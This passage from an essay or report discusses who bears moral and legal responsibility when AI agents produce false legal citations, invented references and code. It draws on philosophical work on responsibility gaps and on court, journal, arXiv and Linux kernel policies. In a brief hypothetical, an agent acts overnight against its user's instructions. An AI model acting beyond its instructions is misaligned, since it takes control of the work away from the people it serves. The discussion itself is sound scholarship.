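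A gap is most plausible in Clare's case. She could have phoned the court to confirm that the case existed, but nobody expects a lawyer to do that thirty times. If a junior colleague had invented the case, we would blame him for lying, but an AI agent invented it, and an agent can't deserve blame. Its developer may have done everything reasonable to prevent inventions. The database company might well have been careless to load a fake case, and if so, we can blame it. But if its checks were reasonable too, nobody is to blame for the false citation.

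The full-responsibility rule treats the three lawyers alike.

### Tracing the blame to an earlier choice

One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that a person can be responsible for something beyond their control if they knowingly took the risk earlier. Philosophers call this tracing. In an example from *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a person with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment, but knew a seizure was possible and chose to drive anyway.

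The chapter applies the same reasoning to the owner of a self-driving car and to a commander who uses an autonomous weapon. Neither can predict a particular accident, but both know, or should know, what kinds to expect. They are therefore legitimate candidates for punishment, though they need not be punished. The chapter accepts that a gap in responsibility may remain if the consequences were unforeseeable.

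Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* summarises a related argument by Johannes Himmelreich. He argues that a commander might have no control over a particular harm that a weapon causes but still control the *risk* of that harm.

Tracing works well for a user who lets an agent file motions overnight, since she could have told it to wait for her approval. It also works for Ann, but it is hardly needed in her case because she could have prevented the error just before filing.

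But this argument is too broad. Everyone who uses an AI agent for legal research should know that it may invent a case. If choosing to use one despite that knowledge were enough for blame, Clare would be as blameworthy as Ann, however carefully she checked the brief. By the same reasoning, every driver who has an accident would be to blame, since all drivers know that cars kill people.

The driver in the example is presumably blameworthy because the risk was unreasonable. If a doctor had cleared them to drive after ten years without a seizure, most of us would judge them much less harshly. So tracing blame to an earlier choice requires asking whether that choice, and the precautions taken with it, were reasonable. Clare's choice was reasonable. If her agent's drafts contain fewer errors than her own, it might even have been the safer option.

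### AI as a tool in somebody's plan

A simpler reply is that AI is only a tool. If a lawyer plans to file a brief and has software draft it, the whole plan is still hers, including the drafting.

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, agrees that machines under remote control create no gap, since they are little more than tools. He thinks this changes as machines do more without human input. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, holds that only a machine with something like free will creates a gap. By that standard, an AI agent that drafts briefs almost certainly doesn't create one.

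Champagne's standard seems too strict for cases of adoption. Clare lacked knowledge, and she would have lacked it whether or not the software had free will.

On the tool view, the filing is the person's own act, which matters for the law, but the person may not have acted badly. If a driver crashes her car because the brakes fail the day after a mechanic inspected them, she has done nothing wrong, even though she was driving.

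### Do existing practices already cope?

Oimann and Tollon think this debate has made little progress because its participants start from different ideas of what responsibility is. Matthias and Sparrow assume that a person must have certain capacities, such as control and knowledge, before it is right to hold her responsible. Others follow the philosopher Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that our practices of resenting, criticising and forgiving each other come first and determine who is responsible.

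Daniel Tigard, a follower of Strawson, argues that technology creates no responsibility gap. On his view, our responsibility practices are flexible and include many responses besides blame, such as demanding an explanation. AI may complicate these practices, but we still have ways to respond.

The court cases give Tigard some support. Judges have dealt with AI-fabricated citations without any new concept of responsibility, and their responses have ranged from criticism alone in *Cohen* to a penalty in *Mata*.

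But even if a practice ensures that people always hold somebody responsible, they can still choose the wrong person. Oimann and Tollon ask us to imagine that most people began to hold young children morally responsible. That wouldn't make the children responsible. Strawson's followers usually answer that a reaction must also be *fitting*. In Clare's case, this brings us back to the original question. Her opponents might resent her when they discover the fake case, but it's hard to see how their resentment would still be fitting once she showed them the entry in the database.

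### Too much responsibility

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. He means answerability, and he thinks a person can be answerable for a harm without having done anything wrong, if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but we would be appalled if he dismissed the accident as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver owes the parents an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and couldn't have prevented the accident.

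Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when we fail to act on it. A father who can't take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. In the same way, the driver's duty to avoid hitting people becomes a duty to do the next best thing for those he has harmed.

Kiener's view is contested. David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, says the driver isn't answerable because the accident doesn't reflect any judgment of his. Kiener admits that he has no conclusive argument, only what he considers the best explanation of our reactions. One could agree that the driver should speak to the parents but see this as a matter of decency rather than responsibility.

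Either way, Clare seems to owe her opponents an explanation, because they lost half a day over a paper she signed. She can easily give one by showing what she searched and what she found, and this would also help the database company remove the fake case.

Others would owe an explanation too. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer named Carol writes software that sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather and speeds the car up. Dan, the car's owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. The car skids and crashes, which wouldn't have happened without both their choices. Kiener considers them both answerable for the whole crash. Sharing responsibility doesn't reduce what each person must answer for, though it may affect how strong each person's duty to answer is.

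When several people are to blame, there is no responsibility gap, even if it is hard to tell how responsible each of them was. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, several people had made mistakes, and investigators had trouble working out how much each had contributed. Similarly, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, three lawyers handled the false citations, and each of them could have caught them.

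Kiener sees a dilemma when so many people are answerable. We can't in practice demand answers from all of them, but demanding answers from only a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener also thinks that a person can volunteer to answer. Under the full-responsibility rule, the signer must answer. That isn't entirely arbitrary, because she chose to use the AI, she had the last chance to check its work and everyone knows her name. But once she has answered, nobody has much reason to question the developer or the database company. Matthias seems to share this concern about companies. The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple.

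### Two careless lawyers

Suppose a fourth lawyer, Dora, skims her brief exactly as Ann did, but all thirty cases it cites happen to exist, so nobody complains.

This is an example of moral luck, in which our judgment of a person seems to depend on something outside their control. If blame depends only on what people control, Ann and Dora deserve equal blame, yet most people would criticise Ann more. They also judge a driver who kills somebody while texting more harshly than one who texts and gets home safely.

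Part of the difference is that we have evidence of Ann's carelessness, because her fake case came to light. To know the same about Dora, we would have to watch her at her desk. Suppose, using the report's earlier made-up numbers, that 5% of unchecked briefs contain a fake case and that opponents or judges catch half of those. If 1,000 lawyers skim their briefs and file them, 25 get caught, though the other 975 were just as careless.

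Even if we knew everything about both lawyers, one difference would remain, because Ann's opponents lost half a day and Dora's lost nothing. On Kiener's view, Ann has a harm to answer for and Dora doesn't, although they are equally to blame. This view seems the most sensible, because luck affects what a person owes to others but not how careless she was.

It also means that someone can be answerable without being blameworthy, and the reverse. Clare was careful but still owes her opponents an explanation, while Dora was careless but has nobody to answer to. A rule triggered only by false citations will therefore sometimes penalise a careful lawyer but not a careless one.

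### Who gets the blame

Danaher is mainly interested in what happens when people want to blame somebody and can't find a suitable target, which he called the retribution gap in 2016. He cites experiments by Carlsmith and Darley in which people mostly punished according to how wrong an act was and how blameworthy the person was, not what would deter others. He argues that as robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish, but usually neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it.

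A strict believer in retribution could reply that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it, so there is no gap to worry about. Danaher agrees as far as desert goes, but he worries that frustrated people may pick a scapegoat or lose faith in the law.

When someone has signed the work, people who want somebody to blame can blame the signer, so the retribution gap will rarely appear, but the danger of scapegoating is greater. Danaher considered a similar solution for robots, in which the managers of the company that releases a robot would answer for it as military commanders answer for their troops. He warned that this can go badly wrong. After the Second World War, an American tribunal sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for his soldiers' crimes, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. A user whose agent acts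 overnight against her instructions has much less at stake, but the objection to blaming her is similar.

Experiments with robots suggest that people's blame depends partly on a robot's appearance and explanations, neither of which, Danaher argues, should affect whether it deserves blame. He describes a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and assigned less blame when it explained what it was doing. In a 2004 study, Hinds and colleagues found that the less human robots looked, the less responsible people held them.

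If the finding about autonomy also applies to software, observers might blame signers less as agents do more of the work alone. A signature could easily cancel that effect by drawing attention to the human. We can't tell from these experiments with robots which effect is stronger. Danaher also sees a risk that companies could design robots to draw some of the blame away from the companies themselves.

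### Would a gap matter?

Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps can exist but doesn't think we should worry much about them. As Champagne quotes him, anyone whose "negligent, reckless or malicious behavior" led to the harm is clearly blameworthy, however autonomous the system was. Gaps arise only where everybody behaved well, so their existence shouldn't make people careless.

Champagne replies that a harmless responsibility gap is a contradiction, like a calamity that bothers nobody. He reasons that responsibility is good because it discourages people from causing harm, so its absence must be bad. He also argues that if a machine really makes its own decisions, nothing links its maker to any particular harm, and we can't call the maker negligent.

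His point about the missing link doesn't apply to people who sign. Ann's signature connects her to the false citation, and her negligence is obvious. The argument about the word "gap" is harder to assess, but Kiener usefully distinguishes two conditions for a gap: responsibility is absent, and we need it. We don't call it a gap that nobody is responsible for the movement of the planets. In this sense of the word, Champagne is right that a gap is always a problem. But Königs can say that nobody is to blame in a case like Clare's and that we don't need anybody to be.

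Matthias himself describes a case of that kind. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, where his radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society shares the cost, as it does for many accidents through taxes and insurance. It isn't clear why a false citation that everyone took reasonable care to prevent should be different.

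*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* asks what we would lose if there were nobody to punish. One purpose of punishment is to prevent the same thing from happening again, but a technician can sometimes do that by fixing the system. Another is to show respect for the victim, which we can also do in other ways, such as holding a funeral. In Clare's situation, the database company could delete the fake case, and she could apologise to her opponents. They would still have lost money, but someone can owe them compensation without deserving blame.

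Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if AI gives people more legitimate excuses, they will take less care. This is a serious concern about Sparrow's programmers, who can point to the machine's unpredictability whether or not they were careful. Clare's excuse, by contrast, is available only to someone who has checked, so it gives lawyers a reason to look up their cases and keep a record of the searches. But lawyers like Ann will claim to have done the same, and a judge can't always tell whether they did.

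Danaher later went further than Königs, arguing in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that we should welcome some gaps. People sometimes face choices in which every option sacrifices something important, and these choices are a heavy burden. Letting a machine decide could spare them that burden, provided we accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

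This has little to do with citations, since checking whether a case exists involves no tragic choice. It could matter in a hospital that uses AI to decide which of two patients gets the last bed. But if the hospital requires a doctor to sign the decision and take full responsibility for it, she bears the burden that Danaher wanted to remove, even though the machine made the choice.

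## Can a person become responsible by saying that they take responsibility?

"I take full responsibility" means different things in AI policies and in apologies. A programmer who submits AI-written code to the Linux kernel says it before anyone knows whether the code works, while the lawyer in *Brooks* said it after he had filed invented quotations.

Goetze's *Moral Entanglement* distinguishes three senses of taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling obligations. The lawyer in *Brooks* accepted fault. The judge gave him credit for his candour, but he would have been equally at fault if he had said nothing.

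The harder question is whether words can create an obligation that wasn't there before. In *The Pluralist View of Taking Responsibility*, Boll (2024) writes that philosophers have asked this about accidents, other people's actions, historical injustices and the results of AI. Suppose Clare, the careful lawyer whose database contained the full text of an invented case, tells her opponents that she takes full responsibility for the false citation. Does she now owe them anything new?

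### Changing duties on purpose

A normative power is the ability to change what people owe each other by an act intended to do so. If you promise to help a friend move on Saturday, you owe him your help, and only he can release you. Consent can remove a duty, as when a patient allows a surgeon to operate. If you break your friend's window, you also acquire a duty, but not because you intended to acquire one.

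Philosophers disagree about what such an act requires. Lewinsohn, in *The 'Natural Unintelligibility' of Normative Powers*, argues that even promising depends on conventions that give acts such as signing on the dotted line their meaning. Koch replies in *Normative powers without conventions* that communicating the right kind of intention is enough, even if society has no practice of doing so. Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers*, thinks that some normative powers don't require any communication.

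The disagreement could matter for a developer who approves several hundred of an agent's commands a day. On Lewinsohn's view, clicking "approve" might count as taking responsibility for the command if programmers had a settled convention that it does. On Koch's view, the developer has to communicate an intention to take on a duty, and someone who clicks to dismiss a pop-up probably doesn't. Signing a court brief should count on either view, since lawyers know what their signature certifies.

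### A blank cheque for blame

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, use a power of this kind to answer Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons. They accept his reasons for not blaming the programmers or the machine, but think a president or general could agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do, even if only that agreement connects her to a particular killing. They call this "blank check" responsibility.

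They reason that people can connect two things just by agreeing to, as they do when they use the word "chair" for chairs. They admit that scapegoating works in much the same way, but they think their proposal is fair because the commander's consent is informed and unforced. She knows that the weapons make their own decisions, and she gives up part of her freedom in exchange for the prestige of her office. A ship's captain already accepts blame for her officers' conduct as part of the job.

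The agreement would also give the commander a strong reason to make sure that the weapons behave properly. If nobody was willing to sign, nobody should deploy them. (Champagne and Tonkens don't endorse the weapons themselves.)

If we replace the general with a lawyer, this looks a lot like the full-responsibility rule. Everyone knows whom to hold responsible, and that person has an incentive to check. One difference is that the lawyer is connected to the harm because she filed the brief, not because of an agreement.

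### Why Kiener rejects the blank cheque

Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, assumes for the sake of argument that AI creates responsibility gaps and asks whether people can close them simply by declaring that they take responsibility. He first argues that Champagne and Tonkens's proposal fails for two reasons.

Kiener's first objection is that blame requires fault, which he understands as doing something harmful or wrong without a justification or an excuse. If the commander was at fault because she sent out a weapon that she knew was defective, she deserves blame whether or not she signed anything. If she took every reasonable precaution, she doesn't deserve blame, and her signature can't change that, just as people can't make themselves worthy of hate by declaring that they are. Knowingly taking a risk doesn't necessarily put her at fault, because taking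 it may have been the right decision. Kiener thinks the same is true of criminal punishment, since a conviction also expresses blame.

Champagne and Tonkens might reply that the law sometimes punishes people who aren't at fault, which lawyers call strict liability. Kiener's second objection is that strict liability doesn't suit war crimes. It normally covers minor offences that carry little stigma, and falls on the people who benefit most from a dangerous activity. A war crime is serious and carries stigma, and the commander isn't the main beneficiary of the war.

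Under Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, a person accepts strict liability for what the weapons do when she takes the job. Her consent would make that liability fairer if it gave her real control over what she was accepting, but she consents only once and can't foresee what the weapons will do. Letting her decide again before each mission would be fairer, but she might refuse, and then the responsibility gap would stay open.

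This second objection is much weaker against a lawyer who signs an AI-written brief. A fine of a few thousand dollars is far less serious than a conviction for a war crime, although the publicity can do real damage. The lawyer benefits directly from the hours the agent saves her. She also decides whether to sign each brief, and she can refuse without leaving a gap in responsibility, because a brief that nobody signs doesn't reach the court.

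The first objection still applies. Clare doesn't become careless by announcing that she takes full responsibility, so it isn't fitting to blame her.

### Taking on a duty to answer

Kiener proposes that people can make themselves answerable, though not blameworthy. Besides explaining what happened, they may then have to apologise, ask how the victims are doing and take steps to prevent similar harm. He concludes that people can take on these obligations "not only ahead of time but also when harm has already been caused".

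Kiener's main argument compares taking responsibility with promising. According to the philosopher David Owens, promises bind us because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. If you promise a friend that you'll turn up on Saturday, he has more than a hope that you will, because you owe it to him. Kiener thinks that victims have a similar interest. They want an explanation, but they also want somebody to owe them one, and they want to decide whether to insist on it. Otherwise, they are left with a misfortune that nobody has to acknowledge. If AI has created a responsibility gap, nobody owes them an explanation until someone takes responsibility. The person who does so also benefits, because it is virtuous to make a sacrifice to help the victims.

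Kiener's second argument relies on a moral theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, which holds that a moral principle is correct if nobody could reasonably reject it. Kiener argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle that lets people make themselves answerable, provided it has sensible limits.

A person can become responsible by saying so only if they were involved in developing or using the AI system. If a stranger claimed responsibility for Clare's citation, her opponents might reasonably find it insulting or suspect that he was protecting somebody. Among those involved, a declaration counts for more from someone who was close to the outcome or made an important contribution to it. Clare was much closer to the outcome than the agent's developer, although the developer may have contributed more to the invention itself.

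A critic could object that the declaration is redundant. If the victims badly need an explanation and Clare can easily give one, perhaps she has to give it whether or not she has said that she takes responsibility. Kiener replies that somebody's interest in having a claim doesn't create the claim. He isn't obliged to paint his neighbour's house, however much the neighbour might want him to be. He also thinks that a person can't properly apologise for something without being responsible for it. Even where a duty already exists, a declaration can make it more definite. If a friend once helped you move, you might already have to help him in return, but he can plan more easily if you promise to come at nine.

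Kiener acknowledges that his proposal "can close an answerability gap, but not necessarily a liability gap". It also depends on somebody choosing to take responsibility, which nobody can guarantee, although he thinks doing so can be a moral duty when the harm is severe and no one else can meaningfully do it.

### The lorry driver and the edge of agency

This debate usually starts with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. *Moral Luck, Responsibility, and Systems of Tort Liability* (Voyiakis, 2020) quotes the original passage. Williams expects the driver to feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab, and calls the driver's feeling agent-regret. Other people will rightly try to comfort the driver by getting him to see the accident more as a spectator would, but we would have doubts about a driver who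 took that view too readily.

He also proposes a test for agent-regret. Suppose the driver wants to compensate the family and then learns that an insurer has already done so, from premiums somebody else paid. If this relieves his unease, he was concerned only that the family shouldn't bear the cost. If he still feels he has to do something himself, he has agent-regret.

The philosopher David Enoch tries to explain this feeling without accepting that bad luck made the driver responsible. In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2012), he argues that a person can sometimes become responsible for something by an act of will. We are responsible for our own actions whatever we say about them. At the other extreme, Enoch can't become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves by announcing that he takes responsibility, because Jefferson's slaveholding is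 too far from anything Enoch did.

Enoch calls the area between these extremes the penumbra of our agency. It includes the actions of our country, the actions of our young children and the consequences of our own acts that we couldn't control. We aren't responsible for these things, but we can make ourselves responsible for them, and sometimes we have a moral duty to. The lorry driver, for example, ought to take responsibility for the child's death even though he isn't responsible for it.

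On this view, Clare was always responsible for filing the brief. The invented case in it is a consequence she couldn't control, so it falls in the penumbra. An unexpected act by an agent running overnight probably does too, unless the user was careless in leaving it to run. The local counsel in Delaware who accepted responsibility for a brief that arrived at the last minute had agreed to vouch for other lawyers, so their errors are much closer to him than Jefferson's acts are to Enoch.

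Voyiakis doubts that we need a special power to explain our reaction to the driver. If the driver immediately says that it wasn't his fault, we may simply worry that he hasn't thought hard enough about what happened. Voyiakis adds that taking responsibility can prevent people from finding out who was at fault, because everyone may treat the case as closed once the driver has accepted responsibility.

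The same can happen with an apology for an AI error. If Clare says "I take full responsibility" and her opponents ask no further questions, the fake case may stay in the database for another lawyer to cite. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* avoided this mistake by examining what each lawyer had done, even after Reeves took the blame.

### Kiener's later account

Kiener has since changed his explanation of what a declaration does. In his 2024 paper, he describes the strongest objection to his earlier view and to Enoch's, which is that nobody can create responsibility just by declaring it. On his later view, the driver is answerable from the moment of the accident, whatever the driver says.

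The declaration is still useful when many people are answerable for the same harm. If one of them volunteers, the victims can hold her answerable without unfairly singling her out.

This gives the declaration a smaller role, but probably a more useful one for AI work. Clare's opponents might not know whether to ask her, the developer or the database company. If she volunteers, they can start with her, but the other two still owe an answer.

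### The guarantor of a loan

Suppose Sam borrows $10,000 from a bank and his sister Rosa guarantees the loan. He spends the money foolishly and stops paying, so Rosa owes the bank whatever he hasn't repaid. She owes it because she agreed to, even though she didn't borrow anything and may have done nothing wrong. Her agreement doesn't make Sam's foolish spending something she did.

A person can take on someone else's liability, as Rosa did when she signed for Sam's debt, because the bank mainly wants its money and doesn't much care who pays. Her signature doesn't transfer the blame, because blame depends on what someone did and why, and signing doesn't change what Sam did. Similarly, Clare could contract to pay her opponents for their lost half day, but the contract wouldn't mean she had been careless.

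A declaration can still lead to blame indirectly. If Rosa has the money and refuses to pay, we can blame her for breaking her word. If Clare promises a client that a second lawyer will read every case and then doesn't arrange it, she is at fault for an omission that might have been fine without the promise. Champagne and Tonkens could defend part of their proposal this way, since a commander who vouches for a weapon might take on a stricter duty to test it. Kiener could agree, because people would then be blaming the commander for failing to test the weapon and not just for a harm she had agreed to answer for.

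*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar order to people who delegate work to AI agents. The person first owes an answer for what happened, and she should normally face blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse it.

Rosa is in a better position than most people who adopt AI output, because her guarantee covers one loan and she can try to recover the money from Sam. Someone who takes "full responsibility" for an agent's work often doesn't know how much harm it could cause, and usually has nobody to recover losses from.

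### When an employer or a publisher requires it

A promise extracted by threats doesn't normally bind the person who made it. Champagne and Tonkens accept that this applies to their blank cheque. They think a commander who is forced to sign isn't liable, and that the person who forced her arguably is.

But not every required declaration is forced. Kiener thinks that institutions can make answerability a condition of certain roles, because explaining yourself is a much lighter burden than accepting blame or punishment for something that wasn't your fault. On this view, it seems clearly acceptable for a medical journal to require its authors to answer for AI-assisted text, since they chose to submit the paper and can check it first.

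The manager with 1,000 contract dates has much less choice about signing if her employer gives her ten hours for a 50-hour check and will dismiss her if she refuses. It's hard to see why her signature should then make her alone responsible. Champagne and Tonkens suggest that soldiers who use autonomous weapons could formally record whether they were willing to use them and whether they accept any responsibility. The manager could similarly state, in a note about the 100 dates she checked, that she signed on her employer's instructions. She would still have to report those checks honestly, because she knows what she did, but her employer should answer for the other 900 dates.

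Requiring people to say that they take responsibility can also make the words less valuable. On Kiener's later account, a volunteer makes it fair for the victims to single her out, but someone who has to "volunteer" hasn't volunteered. Voyiakis similarly argues that if legal institutions encourage people to take responsibility for harms that weren't their fault, people may be pressured to do it too often, and we may judge those who decline by a false standard. Compelled words may also be insincere, which is why the judge in *Mata* didn't order an apology.

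### When the signer can't explain or can't pay

Clare can't explain why the model invented that case, and the model's developer might not be able to either. Her declaration still means something, because she can show her opponents how she checked the case.

*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a paper about authorship, describes an author as somebody who can defend the work, respond to challenges and revise or retract it. It similarly argues that technical opacity doesn't cancel these duties. But opacity can make some of them impossible to carry out. A biologist who publishes an AI-written statistical analysis that she doesn't understand can say what she checked, pass on questions and retract the paper, but she can't defend the method. If she tells readers that she takes full responsibility, they will probably assume that she can defend it. It would be more honest to tell them what she can't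 vouch for.

The paper also points out that people who use AI may end up taking full responsibility for the work but sharing the credit with the system. Champagne and Tonkens wanted to avoid this. They thought a commander who accepts the blame for what autonomous weapons do should also get the praise.

If Rosa has no money, her guarantee is still valid, but the bank may get nothing from it, so banks check a guarantor's finances before they lend. Courts and journals don't check whether a signer could pay for the harm a false document might cause. A volunteer programmer who takes full responsibility for code that thousands of companies run could explain a bug and help fix it, but could never cover the companies' losses.

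Insurance could pay for some of this harm without anyone having to take responsibility for it. Voyiakis discusses New Zealand, where a public scheme replaces individual lawsuits as the way to compensate people for accidental injuries. Voyiakis suggests that a good insurance scheme may make it unnecessary for people to take responsibility for accidents that weren't their fault, just as good safety features in a car reduce the skill its driver needs. Enoch thinks such a scheme should still give people an official way to apologise. An insurer could pay Clare's opponents for their half day, but it couldn't tell them what she had done to check the case.

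## How does the rule work in science, software and consulting?

Scientists, programmers and consultants also take full responsibility for AI-assisted work, but the checks on that work vary a lot. A lawyer has an opponent who gains from finding mistakes in her brief. A scientist usually has a few unpaid reviewers, a programmer has tests that run the code, and a consultant may have only a client who wants the report finished.

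### Why journals don't accept AI as an author

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance many journals follow, argues that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. COPE's position statement adds that they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright because they aren't legal entities. The human authors are therefore responsible for everything. *Authorship and AI Tools*, a similar policy from the engineering society ASME, makes authors "fully responsible" even for the parts an AI tool produced.

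Medical journal editors reason the same way. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors should review and edit what the AI produced and fully cite all quoted material. They must also tell the journal how they used AI, and hiding it can count as misconduct. Florida's Supreme Court, by contrast, forbade its lower courts to require separate disclosures.

*Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, accepts that AI can't take responsibility for a paper but argues that an author doesn't have to. This is somewhat persuasive for team science. A statistician who co-writes a paper on heart surgery probably couldn't defend the surgery, and nobody thinks she should be removed from the author list. But readers still need someone other than the AI to ask when a reference doesn't exist, because the AI can't answer for it.

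### An audit of 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many invented references still get into the scientific literature. The study checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles, and from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before peer review.

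Their software searched two large indexes of scholarly work for the title of each reference and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works, and the software retried titles that it had misread. Finally, it searched Google Scholar for the titles it still hadn't found.

Some real references always fail a search like this, because the journal is obscure or the title is garbled. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as ordinary error and counted only the rise above it as hallucinations. If 10 in every 1,000 references had failed to match in 2021 and 14 in 2025, they would estimate four hallucinations per 1,000, but they couldn't identify which references those were.

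By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which specialises in social science and law. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. An average arXiv paper has about thirty references, so 0.39% is roughly one fake reference for every eight or nine papers.

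This estimate is conservative. A reference passed if its title existed, even if the other details were wrong. The audit also didn't check whether real papers supported the claims they were cited for, and it covered only part of the literature. The estimate could be too high if something other than AI had made references harder to match since 2022. But papers with more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references, which supports the AI explanation.

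The fake references were spread across many papers, making up a small share of the references in each, rather than concentrated in a few junk papers. These papers tended to have inexperienced senior authors, who had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers on arXiv than senior authors on comparable papers.

People who wrote alone or in small teams had markedly higher rates of hallucinated references. Co-authors in large teams may catch each other's mistakes, but large teams may also have more experienced members or use AI less, so the comparison doesn't settle whether extra signers add real checks or just rely on each other.

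Most of the fake citations went uncaught. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations got past arXiv's moderators, who don't set out to check reference lists. The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, where peer reviewers and editors could have caught them. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the preprints' hallucinated references.

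A published fake can then mislead careful people. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and a growing number of these entries match no real publication. A researcher who looks up a fake reference may therefore find an entry for it, as Clare found the invented case in her database. The audit could miss these fakes too, because it accepted a title if several papers had cited it.

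### Bans and rejections

arXiv already had a full-responsibility rule. Research Information quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, as explaining that each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents "irrespective of how the contents were generated". In May 2026 he announced a penalty of one year's ban for authors who leave "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check an AI's output. Hallucinated references count as evidence, and so does a leftover note from the chatbot telling the author to fill in the real numbers.

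According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Dietterich reasoned that "we can't trust anything in the paper" if the authors didn't check it. arXiv treats a false citation as a sign that other things in the paper might be wrong, whereas a court mostly punishes it for the trouble it causes. arXiv's approach makes sense for a paper full of measurements that readers can't quickly repeat.

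After the ban, an author may have to get papers through peer review before posting them. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv typically lifts this condition after three such papers. arXiv normally holds all co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed. But if one member of a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper without clearance, arXiv would leave it to the collaboration to find and punish that person.

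A one-year ban from arXiv could harm a young physicist more than a $1,000 fine harms a lawyer. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can impose the ban consistently, because thousands of offending papers may arrive each year and staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If arXiv punishes only a few, authors have little reason to change. Anna Abalkina, another integrity researcher, welcomed the ban as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills, which sell papers to people who want publications. The audit suggests that it will also affect many ordinary researchers.

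The big computer science conferences have gone further in looking for fake references. ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference with 19,525 submissions that year, ran software that compared every reference with several databases and the web. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. The organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed fake and gave authors a way to appeal. ICLR also warned reviewers that it might reject their own papers if their reviews contained hallucinated references.

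ACL, a conference on language processing, ran its check later. Its reviewers had already found many nonexistent references, but a final automated search found more in over 100 accepted papers, and human experts confirmed the results. The organisers rejected all of these papers, though they knew that some authors might have booked travel. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, was less thorough. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes an outside analysis that found hallucinated references in at least 53 papers accepted there in 2025.

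Authors could run similar checks before they submit. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten AI models and found that citations were accurate 95.6% of the time when at least three models agreed on them. Looking up each title is still more direct.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* now requires every paper to include a section on AI use. The sample text ends with a sentence in which the authors take responsibility for the final content. Readers learn very little from a sentence copied from a template. The template also suggests that authors describe their checks, such as having two of them test the AI-written code, and readers learn much more from that.

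### What a programmer signs

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, but must add a line that begins "Signed-off-by". By adding this line, the contributor certifies, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, roughly that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. The certificate does not cover whether the code works.

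The kernel's duty to review AI-written code helps fill that gap. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also requires contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't, the maintainers, who each look after part of the kernel, may reject the patch without a detailed review. Maintainers may also ask for extra tests or put the patch at the back of the queue. A maintainer can stop a bad patch before anyone runs it, whereas a judge usually deals with a bad brief after the opponent has lost time on it.

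Programmers can also test a patch instead of relying on someone to read it well. Under the Linux kernel documentation, an AI assistant that finds a bug that looks serious should try to write a program that triggers it, fix the bug, and confirm that the fix works. The assistant must report anything it couldn't build or test, and it must never send a patch itself. The manager with 1,000 contract dates needed this kind of report. But tests catch only the problems somebody thought to test for, as the programmers who forgot about refunds found out.

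Kernel developers have also added AI reviewers. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, describes a review bot called Sashiko and a plan to run several leading models on each patch, partly to filter out problems that a single model has hallucinated. According to Sashiko's published figures, it found 53.6% of a set of bugs that human reviewers had missed.

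Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, complained about the bot's false alarms and objected that it had issued a formal reviewer's statement, which he thought only a human could make. The second objection applies COPE's argument about authors to reviewers, since a bot that can find a bug still can't take responsibility for a patch it approved.

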